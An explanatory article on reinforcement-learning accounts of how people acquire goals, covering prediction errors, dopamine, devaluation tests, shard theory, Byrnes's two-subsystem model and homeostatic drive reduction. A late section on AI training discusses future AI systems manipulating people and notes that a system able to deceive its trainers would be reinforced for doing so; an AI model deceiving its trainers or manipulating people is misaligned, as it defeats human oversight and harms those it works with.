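# Reinforcement learning models of how people form and revise goals

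## Reinforcement learning and the question of where goals come from

Reinforcement learning is a mathematical account of how an agent can learn from the consequences of its behaviour. The agent tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to build programs that play chess or control robots, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same equations to model learning in animals and people. In the usual form of the theory, somebody has already decided what earns reward.

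People set some of their own goals. Someone decides to learn the cello or run a marathon, feels pleased or disappointed with their progress for a year or two, and then gives it up for something else. Several research groups have tried to extend reinforcement learning to cover this, mostly by modeling a person as several interacting learners or by letting a learner set its own reward.

### Reward, value and prediction error

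Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) give the textbook vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*. At each moment the agent is in a state, which is a description of its situation. It takes an action, which leads to a new state and yields a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) use chess as an example in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. The state is the position of the pieces together with facts such as whose turn it is, and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

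Since that reward arrives only at the end of the game, the agent needs another way to judge a position on the twelfth move. It uses value, which is the total future reward it expects from a state or from an action taken there, discounted for delay. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 for every step of waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, to the value of the present state. A state can therefore have a high value even if it yields no reward itself.

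In models of the brain, "reward" means an internal signal. The juice a monkey drinks or the money a volunteer takes home only triggers that signal.

A new learner does not know the values of its states, so it starts from guesses and corrects them. The standard method, temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, makes a correction at every step. It computes a prediction error, δ, from the reward r, the discount factor γ, and the estimated values V of the state just left (s) and the state just reached (s′):

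δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a rat stands at a junction in a maze and estimates the junction's value at 0.4. It turns left into a corridor that it already values at 0.9. There is no food yet, so the reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.41. The rat then adds a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate, to its old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.441. If the corridor's value stays the same, repeated visits will raise the rat's estimate of the junction towards 0.81, where the error is zero and learning stops.

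The rat in this example has learned without eating anything. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, then the earlier states were undervalued. This is how value spreads backwards from an outcome to whatever reliably comes before it.

Neuroscientists are interested in these equations largely because of dopamine, a chemical messenger released by certain midbrain cells. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from macaques with the temporal-difference equation. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine cells fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing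 did not change when a fully expected reward arrived. The timing of the firing also matches the equation. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), a late reward produces a dip when it was due and a burst when it comes.

A match of this kind could still be a by-product of learning. Better evidence that the signal drives learning comes from an effect known as blocking. A rat that has already learned that a tone predicts food will learn almost nothing about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the expected food produces no error to learn from. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues supplied the error artificially by stimulating rats' dopamine cells with light, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other laboratories have since found the basic firing pattern in several species using several recording methods.

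It is less certain that dopamine carries prediction errors about reward alone, and dopamine signals also differ between the brain regions that receive them. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats and found that it followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the reward-only account considerably or to abandon it.

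### Stored values, planning and the devaluation test

An agent can estimate the value of an action in two ways. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates both with the drive home from work. A commuter who has driven one route hundreds of times can take it again because past success has given it a high stored value. This is model-free control, which is quick but adapts slowly because stored values change only through new experience. If the commuter's partner has asked for toilet paper, the usual route is wrong, and the commuter has to use a mental map to work out a way past the shop. This is model-based control, in which the agent keeps a model of which actions lead where and computes values from it when needed. The model-free idea goes back to Edward Thorndike, who held that animals repeat actions that have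 brought reward. The model-based idea goes back to Edward Tolman, who argued that animals also learn maps of their surroundings without any reward.

A laboratory game called the two-step task separates model-free from model-based learning. A participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other planet, where the participant picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the participant wins treasure. A model-free learner will choose the same ship again, because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. People's choices show a mixture of both patterns. When Otto and colleagues made participants hold numbers in mind during the game, the model-based pattern almost disappeared. Most experiments on goals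 are organised around this distinction, though some researchers doubt that the mind divides so neatly.

It also underlies outcome devaluation, the standard test for a goal. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by poisoning it, and then gives the rat the lever again. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes the version for people, in which participants get no feedback during the test because feedback would allow new learning. A model-free rat should keep pressing, because its stored value for the lever was, say, 0.8 before the food went bad, and nothing has happened at the lever to lower it. A model-based rat follows the chain from lever to food, finds that the food is now worth nothing, and stops.

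In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use the test to distinguish goals from desires and habits. A desire may never affect behaviour, and a habit may persist when it no longer makes sense, whereas a goal combines with new knowledge to change what the animal does. The two experimental traditions also agree to a useful degree. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), people who had learned in a model-based way were later more sensitive to devaluation.

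The test is harder to interpret in people than in rats. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that volunteers with three days of training kept pressing a key for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, while volunteers with one day of training cut back. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of the apparent habits in this research were not habits. Participants who were full might still want to take the snacks home, or might think that a high score would please the experimenters. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, the amount of training made no difference, and most adjusted their responses. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who did not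 adjust, and some had misunderstood the instructions.

So stopping is good evidence that a person was responding in pursuit of a goal, but continuing to respond is much weaker evidence of a habit. The experimenter has to establish what the participant wants rather than assume it.

### A reward function without a designer

Reinforcement learning theory generally takes as given a reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each state or experience. A planner that works out that a lever leads to food still needs this function to determine what the food is worth. Model-free and model-based control are both ways to gain more of the reward it assigns. In engineering, a designer writes the function, and in an experiment, the researcher tells participants that points are good. Amir and colleagues point out that there is typically no ground-truth reward function to find for an animal or a person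 in ordinary life, because the function depends on what the individual is pursuing at the time.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, think the gap has been easy to overlook because most studies train or instruct participants to follow the experimenter's objective. Outside such studies, goals change what counts as a reward. For example, runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the finishing times they were aiming for. Even the value of food depends on the state of the body, so some models define reward as a reduction in the difference between the body's current state and the state it needs.

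The omission can also distort ordinary experiments. *What's the Goal?* (Migó and Treadway, 2026) describes two people doing the same learning task, one trying to earn as much as possible and the other trying to avoid embarrassing mistakes. A researcher who fits a standard model to their choices may conclude that they learn differently, when they may only want different things.

An obvious reply is that natural selection set the reward function. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, grants that innate signals for food, sex or bodily harm suit the learning equations well, because they are simple and stable and can correct value estimates in the way the equations require. But if these signals are all that a person ultimately pursues, then love and science are only means of triggering them. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals that people acquire, such as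 the flourishing of their children, the account fits how people describe themselves but starts a regress. Acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, learning needs a target, and the goal was meant to provide that target. Molinaro and Collins concede a similar circle in their account, where goals determine rewards and rewards help to determine which goals a person chooses. They suspect that the circle is real and that it may help to explain how lasting interests and addictions develop. They may be right, but it is easier to explain how an interest grows with such a circle than to explain how it began.

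The question of where goals come from combines several questions, and much apparent disagreement arises because different models address different ones. For example, a woman who has never raced might decide in October to run a marathon in April. The first question is how finishing a 42-kilometre run became something she could want at all. The second is why she selected that goal, when she could also have joined a choir or entered a shorter race. Migó and Treadway suggest that people weigh a goal's value, how reachable it is and how far off its drawbacks and benefits are. The third question is what keeps the goal in control of her behaviour on a wet January morning, when staying in bed has more immediate appeal. The fourth is how she revises the goal, since a knee injury in February may lead her to enter the half marathon instead or give up.

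Migó and Treadway propose that some people with depression or anxiety register quite accurately that their effort is getting them nowhere, yet keep the same unreachable goal. Their prediction errors would be intact, but their ability to revise goals would be impaired. This is still a hypothesis, with suggested tests, but it shows why an account of how people learn from errors need not explain how they revise their goals.

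### Rival definitions of a goal

Researchers do not agree on a definition of a goal. Migó and Treadway list five in use, and each leads to a different description of the woman's training.

The most common definition treats a goal as a desired state. Her goal is then to have crossed the finishing line, and in the simplest formal version the reward is 1 in that state and 0 in every other. The training matters only because it leads there. A second definition, from work on breaking long tasks into parts, treats a goal as a temporally extended sub-policy, or "option", which is a course of behaviour with its own stopping condition. Under this definition, her goal is the training programme itself, which governs what she does each day and ends with the race.

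A goal can also be described without an end point. If it is a habit-like attractor, it is a pattern that behaviour returns to after a disturbance. When a runner misses a week with flu and then drifts back to running at six in the morning, her goal, on this view, is that tendency to drift back.

A goal may be a reward function, which scores outcomes. For a runner, finishing in four hours and ten minutes scores higher than finishing in four and a half hours, and an injury lowers the score. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* draws a related contrast between a target state, which one reaches or fails to reach, and a metric of success. A goal may also be a task set, the current rules for what to notice and how to respond. While the runner is in training, a steep street is a chance to practise hills and a late party is a threat to Sunday's long run. Molinaro and Collins make the same point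 with two skiers on one slope, one racing and the other looking for friends. The gates direct the racer's turns but are irrelevant to the other skier, who wants the shortest way to a friend.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose the organisers cancel the race in March and she keeps running every morning. If her goal was the desired state, she no longer has a way to reach it, and her running is now a habit or serves some other goal. If her goal was an attractor, she still has it, as her persistence shows. The devaluation test supports the first conclusion, because it counts insensitivity to a changed outcome as evidence against a goal. The claim that people hold on to their goals for too long could therefore be an empirical finding under one definition and nearly true by definition under another.

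Molinaro and Collins define a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about. The most useful definition for comparing the models is close to theirs. From here on, a goal is a represented outcome that a person selects and that then determines what counts as success. This definition distinguishes the goal from the reward. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the traditional view that every goal amounts to maximising future reward and find it insufficient, and there are proofs that reward functions of the usual kind cannot express certain goals.

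### Four positions

Researchers have proposed four broad, competing accounts of where human goals come from. In the first, circuits specified by the genome compute reward for such things as food, pain and social contact, and people learn all their other goals from that reward. A reward function and a goal are therefore "related but different", as the forum post *We need a field of reward function design* puts it. In the second, each need has its own learner, or module, with a separate reward and separate value estimates, and what a person pursues depends on arbitration, the rule that turns the modules' preferences into a single action. In the third, reward depends on the goal, so an abstract outcome with no previous worth becomes rewarding once a person aims at it. Molinaro and Collins (2025) examine this ability in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*.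 The fourth adds a higher-level learner that chooses goals for the learner below it. Expected prediction errors guide this choice in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), while learning progress, the rate at which performance is improving, guides it in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024).

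## First position: goals are learned from innate reward

The first position holds that innate rewards train a large general-purpose learner, which over the years comes to value things that the reward circuits cannot recognise. A genome can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, for example, but not one that responds to the finishing line of a marathon, because the concept of a marathon has to be learned.

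The most detailed versions of this idea come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Its researchers became interested in human development because people are the only generally intelligent beings known to have acquired human values. The two most relevant accounts are shard theory and Steven Byrnes's theory of a learning system and a steering system. Both appeared mainly as online essays and rely on other people's experiments.

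### From a lucky taste of juice to a plan

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published shard theory in 2022. They assume that most of the cortex starts with roughly random connections, that the brain constantly learns to predict its own sensory input, and that hardwired circuits deep in the brain deliver reward. When reward arrives, the brain strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before, a step known as credit assignment. A circuit that has no information about the content of those computations can still do this by timing, for example by strengthening everything that was active in the last thirty seconds but not just before that.

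CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the process with a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and these thoughts generalise to similar occasions. Many such episodes create a lasting influence on the person's decisions in favour of friendship. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and it is active only in some situations.

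Their main example, which *shard theory is it true for humans* retells, is an infant who enjoys juice. She first gets juice by luck, when she waves her arms and her hand closes on a pouch. The hardwired circuit then strengthens everything that was going on at that moment, including some random twitching and a reach towards a pouch-shaped patch in the middle of her view. Because only the reach reliably brings juice, later rewards reinforce it and not the twitching, until grabbing a pouch she can see is almost a reflex.

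The reflex is useless when the pouch is behind her. But sometimes she happens to turn round, or cries until an adult brings the pouch, and then the reflex can work. Reward also strengthens the turning and the crying, and short pieces of behaviour link up into longer ones. Meanwhile, her predictive learning builds a model of the world that includes where pouches are usually kept. Thoughts that draw on this model, such as a thought about the kitchen cupboard, tend to come before juice, so reward strengthens them too. Eventually the child has a shard that responds to the idea of juice and favours any plan she expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner describe the shard as bidding for these plans, while other shards bid for their own.

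The child has a goal, in the sense of a represented outcome that determines success, only at this last stage. It grew out of a reflex, and she never adopted it at any particular moment. Unlike the modules of the second position, or the subagents in informal theories of the mind as a crowd, shards need no separate rewards, because the same innate signals train all of them.

### A hardwired system that trains a learned one

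In a series of posts that includes *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they have to learn their contents from scratch. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its early outputs are random and of no use to the animal. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of what it does. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists one specific rule after another. Its rules include producing goosebumps when the body is cold and starting to reward the cortex for finding food when the body is short of it.

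Each subsystem has its own senses. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, since the shape is often a bird. The genome can connect a detector for such shapes to a circuit for running away only if the detector's location is predictable. Detectors in the visual cortex do not meet this condition, because the cortex learns its own patterns and a given pattern may end up in different cells in different mice. The steering subsystem therefore has its own, cruder visual system. By the same reasoning, it has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity, even though people care a great deal about both.

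Byrnes explains this with a loop that runs continuously while a person is awake. It begins when what he calls the thought generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex, produces a thought. This may be a memory, a plan or an action already in progress. The senses and the person's model of the world limit which thoughts are possible, so somebody sitting at a desk in Boston cannot normally think that they are diving off Madagascar.

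Learned predictors called thought assessors then take the thought as input. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, such as salivation or crying. A particularly important one predicts valence, the brain's overall judgement of whether a thought is good or bad. Together, the assessors convert any thought, however abstract, into a standard set of predictions that hardwired circuits can use.

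The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from its own senses, such as pain and hunger, and sets the actual valence. It usually uses the assessor's estimate but can override it. For example, if an animal that has learned to dislike a very salty taste becomes dangerously short of salt, the steering subsystem will assign a positive valence to the prospect of salt even though the learned estimate is still negative.

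A thought with positive valence persists and can set off movements or further thoughts, while one with negative valence fades and the generator produces another. Somebody who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to the café is comparing the two in this way. Rats may do something similar, since recordings from the hippocampus suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines first one path and then the other.

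Learning comes at the end of the loop, when the assessors correct their predictions towards the response the steering subsystem actually gave, and the thought generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts with high valence. The valence assessor does much the same job as a value estimate in a textbook model, and Byrnes thinks it learns by a method close to temporal-difference learning. Reward in textbook models depends on the state and the action, but in Byrnes's model it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

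### How a cake becomes a goal

Byrnes uses prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, to show how the loop produces a desire. Suppose he took his first bite two years ago. Beforehand he might have said, and believed, that the cake would be delicious, but his assessors predicted only a mild response. When he ate it, the cortex used signals from his taste buds to learn what the cake tasted like, while the brainstem used them to trigger salivation, hormones and a change in heart rate, all stronger than the assessors had predicted. The steering subsystem sent a correction, and the assessors adjusted their connections to whatever in the current thought would have predicted the response, in this case the concept of eating prinsesstårta. From then on, that concept alone raised the predicted valence.

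Byrnes imagines a sequence of thoughts that runs from idle musing about cake, through a possible plan and a decision, to moving a forkful towards the mouth. The last thoughts often come just before eating, and earlier thoughts are often followed by later ones. The assessors learn this pattern, so value spreads back from later thoughts to earlier ones, just as it spread back through places in the rat's maze. Moving towards a real plan then raises valence and tends to stick, while drifting back towards daydreaming lowers it, so the person goes from wanting cake to taking steps to get it, such as phoning the bakery.

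This is the least developed part of the theory, and Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of it. A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of eating it far more than looking up the nearest cash machine does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal that separates workable plans from fantasies, because people can tell them apart, and that the assessors learn early in life to use it. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage so that it no longer depends on what the signal is. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people can tell plans from fantasies, which a full theory of planning would have to explain.

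Byrnes also considers someone who feels sick today but wants to order the cake for next week. One assessor predicts that ordering is likely to lead to eating, and the steering subsystem responds with aversion. The person may order the cake anyway, either because the predicted valence of having it is high enough or because they find it attractive to think of themselves as someone with good foresight. In the second case, a learned idea about oneself helps outweigh a bodily signal, although the idea's attraction also ultimately comes from innate reward.

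### Why people do not simply chase reward

Both accounts hold that even if reward trains everything, people need not want reward itself. Training can make reward more frequent without producing a learner that thinks about reward. The infant comes to represent juice because she was thinking about juice, not reward, when the reward arrived and changed her brain.

Shard theorists illustrate the point with the example of heroin. Most adults know that it would activate their reward circuits more strongly than almost anything else, and most avoid it. They foresee that taking it would create a powerful new shard that would outweigh their concern for their work and families, so their present shards lead them to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to a student who turns down the best-paid branch of law because they worry it would make them more selfish. A person who wanted only to maximise reward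 would have no reason to make either decision.

In Byrnes's account, too, the concept that acquires valence is eating the cake, and planning is then a search for thoughts that contain the cake. He adds that people cannot directly control their own assessors, because the assessors are trained only by signals from the brainstem. A person can influence them by choosing what to think about but cannot decide to find a dull task thrilling. Byrnes thinks evolution built in this limit to stop creatures from rewarding themselves for nothing.

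Addiction shows that the protection is incomplete. Neither account rules out a person who comes to pursue a drug's effect for its own sake, and shard theory can describe a drinker who carefully avoids bars for weeks and then gives in at the sight of one. The claim is only that training can lead to pursuit of the reward signal but does not do so automatically.

### Wants that the genome cannot name

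In an essay on Byrnes's theory for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires, though nothing in the hypothalamus represents scientists or admiration. On Byrnes's account, an assessor has learned from simpler episodes which thoughts come before the innate response involved in shame, and these now include the concept of an admired colleague. Laughter may work similarly. Byrnes believes innate circuits trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling. An assessor then learns which more abstract situations have the same effect, and a child who laughed at peekaboo comes to laugh at awkward remarks as an adult.

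Shard theory does not require a predictor of the innate response. Past praise and disapproval have strengthened certain ways of thinking around other people, such as checking a claim twice before saying it to an expert, and the learned concept of an expert now triggers them. Shard theory would explain the woman's decision to run a marathon by earlier occasions when running led to approval or relief, which strengthened the thoughts that came before. Byrnes would add that her assessors respond in the present, when she pictures her friends at the finish.

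The two theories differ most over whether a thought can bring reward by itself. Shard theorists have described thinking as largely a black box to the brainstem, which can detect sugar but can't tell whether an argument is good. They acknowledge that this leaves it unclear how a crude reward circuit could help people get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, often long afterwards and without any new punishment. In Byrnes's theory the assessors score every thought, so reconsidering a decision can immediately change its valence. This gives his account an advantage in explaining how people revise goals. For example, a runner with a knee injury can work out that the half marathon is now the better plan, and come to want it, before she has had any reward from running one.

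Pope and Turner also disagree with Byrnes about how much the genome provides. They describe the innate reward circuitry as crude, while Byrnes expects a long list of innate drives, including those behind guilt, sympathy and the wish for status.

### What cell types can show

A recent argument from anatomy bears on that disagreement. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to have the greatest variety of neurons, and one prominent estimate put the number of cortical types as high as 1,000. In 2023 several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted cells by their active genes. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety was in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and nearby regions. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain far more neurons but repeat largely the same types.

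Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which the number of cell types in a region grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to an exponent. The exponent is below 1 in the learning regions, so doubling the neurons less than doubles the types, and above 1 in the steering regions, where the types more than double. They attribute the difference to what the regions do. A general learning algorithm can grow by adding copies of the same unit, which may be how the human cortex reached twice the size of the chimpanzee's within six million years. Innate behaviours have less in common. Swallowing, for example, requires precise timing across dozens of muscles and coordination with breathing, and its circuitry is of little use for anything else.

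Some experiments link particular cells in these regions to particular motives. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. People given electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus, usually patients, have reported despair and shame.

The atlases make it more likely that evolution put a great deal of specific information into the steering regions, which fits Byrnes's long list of drives better than a handful of crude signals. They do not show how much of the variety in cell types relates to reward, since circuits for breathing and swallowing also need specialised cells. A uniform set of cell types does not prove that the cortex starts out blank, because the genome could influence how those cells connect. The argument is not independent of Byrnes's theory, and the publications supporting it share one set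 of data and one interpretation. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, whose Asterisk essay cites one of the 2023 atlases, which Chen worked on, as evidence for Byrnes's theory.

Marblestone's best evidence for the learned side of the theory comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times. Dopamine cells in its brain signal whether each note came closer to the memorised version than expected, and these signals diminish when the bird sings to a potential mate. So a brain can compute reward by comparing behaviour with something it has learned, and can change that computation depending on the situation. No one knows whether human shame or ambition arises in the same way. Marblestone considers the details of the theory far from validated and expects that testing them would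 take large brain-mapping projects.

### The objection from genetics

The strongest scientific criticism of shard theory comes from evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics. It rests on heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a given population that goes with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49 per cent. The figure for political values is about 40 per cent, and researchers have also reported genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions and attitudes to risk. Growing up in the same household typically explained very little of the difference between people. Critics ask why genes should predict how people vote if everyone builds their values from the same few simple rewards.

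Turner replies that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable, though the genome is unlikely to contain any mathematics. Genes might change how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their cells first connect, and so make mathematics easier for some children than for others. In the same way, a gene that makes approval more rewarding or novelty less so could shift a person's politics in a particular society without encoding anything about political parties. Heritability figures cannot show whether genes influence a value indirectly like this or specify it directly. Some heritability should even follow from the first position, as long as innate rewards vary in strength from person to person.

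Critics also attack the claim that the genome has no access to learned concepts. Pope and Turner argue that the genome cannot make people fear death by detecting thoughts of death, because the concept will probably not form in a predictable place in the brain. The critics answer that the genome builds a spine without looking up its design, so it should not have to look up a concept either. But the cells of a spine develop where the genome directs them, whereas a learned concept may depend on different neurons in each person. Pope and Turner have the better argument here, but evolution can get round the problem by using cues that regularly accompany the thing that matters. For example, newborn babies turn towards faces long before they have any concept of a person.

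The criticism applies more strongly to the view that the innate circuits are few, crude, the same in everyone and active only early in life. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. This may be partly because older children choose more of their own surroundings. Innate drives can also change with age, and Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank alter their relative strength. Byrnes's account can accommodate these late genetic effects more easily than the original form of shard theory can.

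### Values from language and other people

Most values could come from culture, even though the twin studies seem to leave little room for upbringing. The families in a twin study usually share a language, a legal system and much the same schools, and something that everyone in a sample shares cannot explain the differences among them. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that most values do come from culture.

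Millidge thinks human values are mainly concepts in language, and that people learn them as they learn other concepts, by predicting what they will hear and read. Children form a clear idea of honesty because adults talk about it constantly and use it to judge one another. Concepts that often occur together end up close together in the brain's representation, and some of the appeal of one passes to the others. Millidge uses this to explain why people tend to hold the same sets of political opinions even when the opinions have no logical connection. A person who favours one policy keeps hearing it mentioned alongside another, and gradually comes to like the second.

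Innate reward still governs behaviour when someone is hungry or in danger. In a rich country, though, such needs are mostly met, and innate reward gives little guidance about what to do with a free afternoon or a career. People then rely on ideas about what they *should* do, which come largely from their culture. According to Millidge, a planner can act on these ideas directly by generating a plan that fits them. The cortex can also send signals to the dopamine system that make a learned concept work like a new reward, which then trains the rest of the brain. As evidence that the cortex can influence innate responses, Millidge mentions that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one.

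This explains how a conversation or a book can change what a person cares about with no obvious reward involved, which shard theory handles awkwardly. Millidge presents his theory as speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". One doubtful premise is that innate reward fades once people are fed and safe. People still want status and affection then, and free time lets them pursue both.

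Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *Foom & Doom 2*. Observing what other people do or value teaches a person facts, and facts alone do not create a desire. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns where to get it, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already want some. People copy each other a great deal, but Byrnes holds that they do so because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always originates in reward. For example, they become more likely to try skateboarding when someone they admire takes it up, and less likely when someone they despise does.

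The skateboarding example is a good argument against learning by exposure alone, because the same exposure has opposite effects in the two cases. Millidge can accept it, because in his account people give more weight to sources they feel close to. He would then need to explain why they feel close to those sources, and innate social reward is an obvious candidate. But Byrnes's claim is very hard to refute, because almost any case will fit if the reward behind an act of imitation may be indirect and unconscious. He says himself that nobody knows which innate circuits lie behind his occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. Until someone identifies the circuits, his claim that "it always goes back to reward" is more of a research programme than a finding.

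For the marathon, the two views are easy to combine. The distance, the event and its prestige come from culture, and innate social reward may explain why prestige matters to her. The remaining dispute is whether a learned value still depends on innate reward to persist, or whether the concept can be rewarding by itself. Experiments in which arbitrary outcomes become rewarding bear on this question more directly than either essay does, and they belong to the third position.

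### From human development to AI training

Researchers study how human values form partly to predict what AI systems will value, and they reach very different conclusions. Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether a superhuman AI would pursue a single objective ruthlessly or have a jumble of desires that depend on context. Shard theorists think the jumble is more likely. Human reward circuits are crude and were selected for reproduction, yet many people grow up caring about others. AI developers can choose what to reinforce, a choice humans did not have about their own reward circuits. Even partial success would be valuable on this view, because a system with some humane shards would give weight to human interests. Pope, who thinks that human values form by principles much like those of present-day deep learning, has put the risk of catastrophe at around 5 per cent.

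Millidge is also fairly hopeful, for a different reason. A system trained on human writing should form recognisably human concepts of value, because people get theirs from much the same material. It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning can make the system act on those concepts and continue to do so.

Byrnes thinks language models are a poor guide to future AI systems. A language model learns to predict human text and outputs its predictions directly, so it picks up human-like conduct along with human-like skill. People don't work this way, and can predict the end of a friend's sentence without any urge to say it. Byrnes agrees that the models he discussed in *Foom & Doom 2* seemed mostly nice. He expects further training on task success to erode this niceness, and future systems to learn more as brains do, from reward. Unless those systems have human social drives, which nobody yet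 knows how to write as code, he expects them to treat people as objects to be manipulated. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* likewise ties the most extreme fears to much more capable future systems, not current language models.

Chen and Macosko also lean towards this view. They suggest that AI developers have copied the brain's learning regions but neglected its steering regions, and that adjusting a trained model with human feedback is a weak substitute for the many opposing drives that evolved to keep an animal's behaviour in check.

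If the first position is right, people show that innate reward and a general learner can produce lasting concern for things the reward circuits cannot represent. But they are only one example, with one set of rewards that evolution had a very long time to adjust. Pope and Turner can be optimistic only if the details of those rewards matter rather little, whereas Byrnes's pessimism requires that they matter a great deal. His main human evidence is that some sociopaths understand other people perfectly well but do not care about them, so intelligence does not by itself make people kind. The point about intelligence is fair, but the evidence comes partly from his own acquaintance with a few such people, and it does not show which missing drive is responsible.

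Children also grow up among people who are about as capable as the children will ever be, and who notice and respond when they lie. A critic of shard theory argued that this may be what keeps human values cooperative, and that it would not carry over to a much more powerful AI. Turner answered that power matters only through the reinforcement it leads to, so developers should focus on providing the right reinforcement. But a system that can deceive its trainers will also receive reinforcement for deceiving them, and a child's parents are harder to fool. The human case is relevant to reinforcement learning, where a reward signal shapes what the system comes to pursue. It is much less relevant to systems that get most of their behaviour from predicting text, if Byrnes is right that people have no equivalent of that process.

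## Second position: each need has its own learner

The second position gives each need its own learner, whereas in the first position all innate rewards train one large learner. A person who comes home hungry and tired has one learner for getting food and another for getting rest, and arbitration between them determines whether the person goes to the kitchen or to bed.

Most models of this kind deal with bodily needs and build on a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process that keeps bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

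### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate reward from the state of the body instead of leaving it to a designer. Each regulated variable has a set point, which is its ideal level, and the animal's drive D is its overall distance from those set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

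Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and the exponents n and m control the shape of the function. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The idea comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

Suppose an animal has two needs, both with a set point of 5, and their current levels are 3 and 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is √(2⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.49. Raising the first level by one unit lowers the drive to √(1⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.03, so the reward is about 0.46. Raising the second level by one unit lowers the drive to √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.85, so the reward is about 6.64.

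Raising the second need brings more reward partly because it is further from its set point. Its deficit also reduces the reward for raising the first need. If the second need had been fully satisfied, raising the first from 3 to 4 would have brought a reward of 3 instead of 0.46. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

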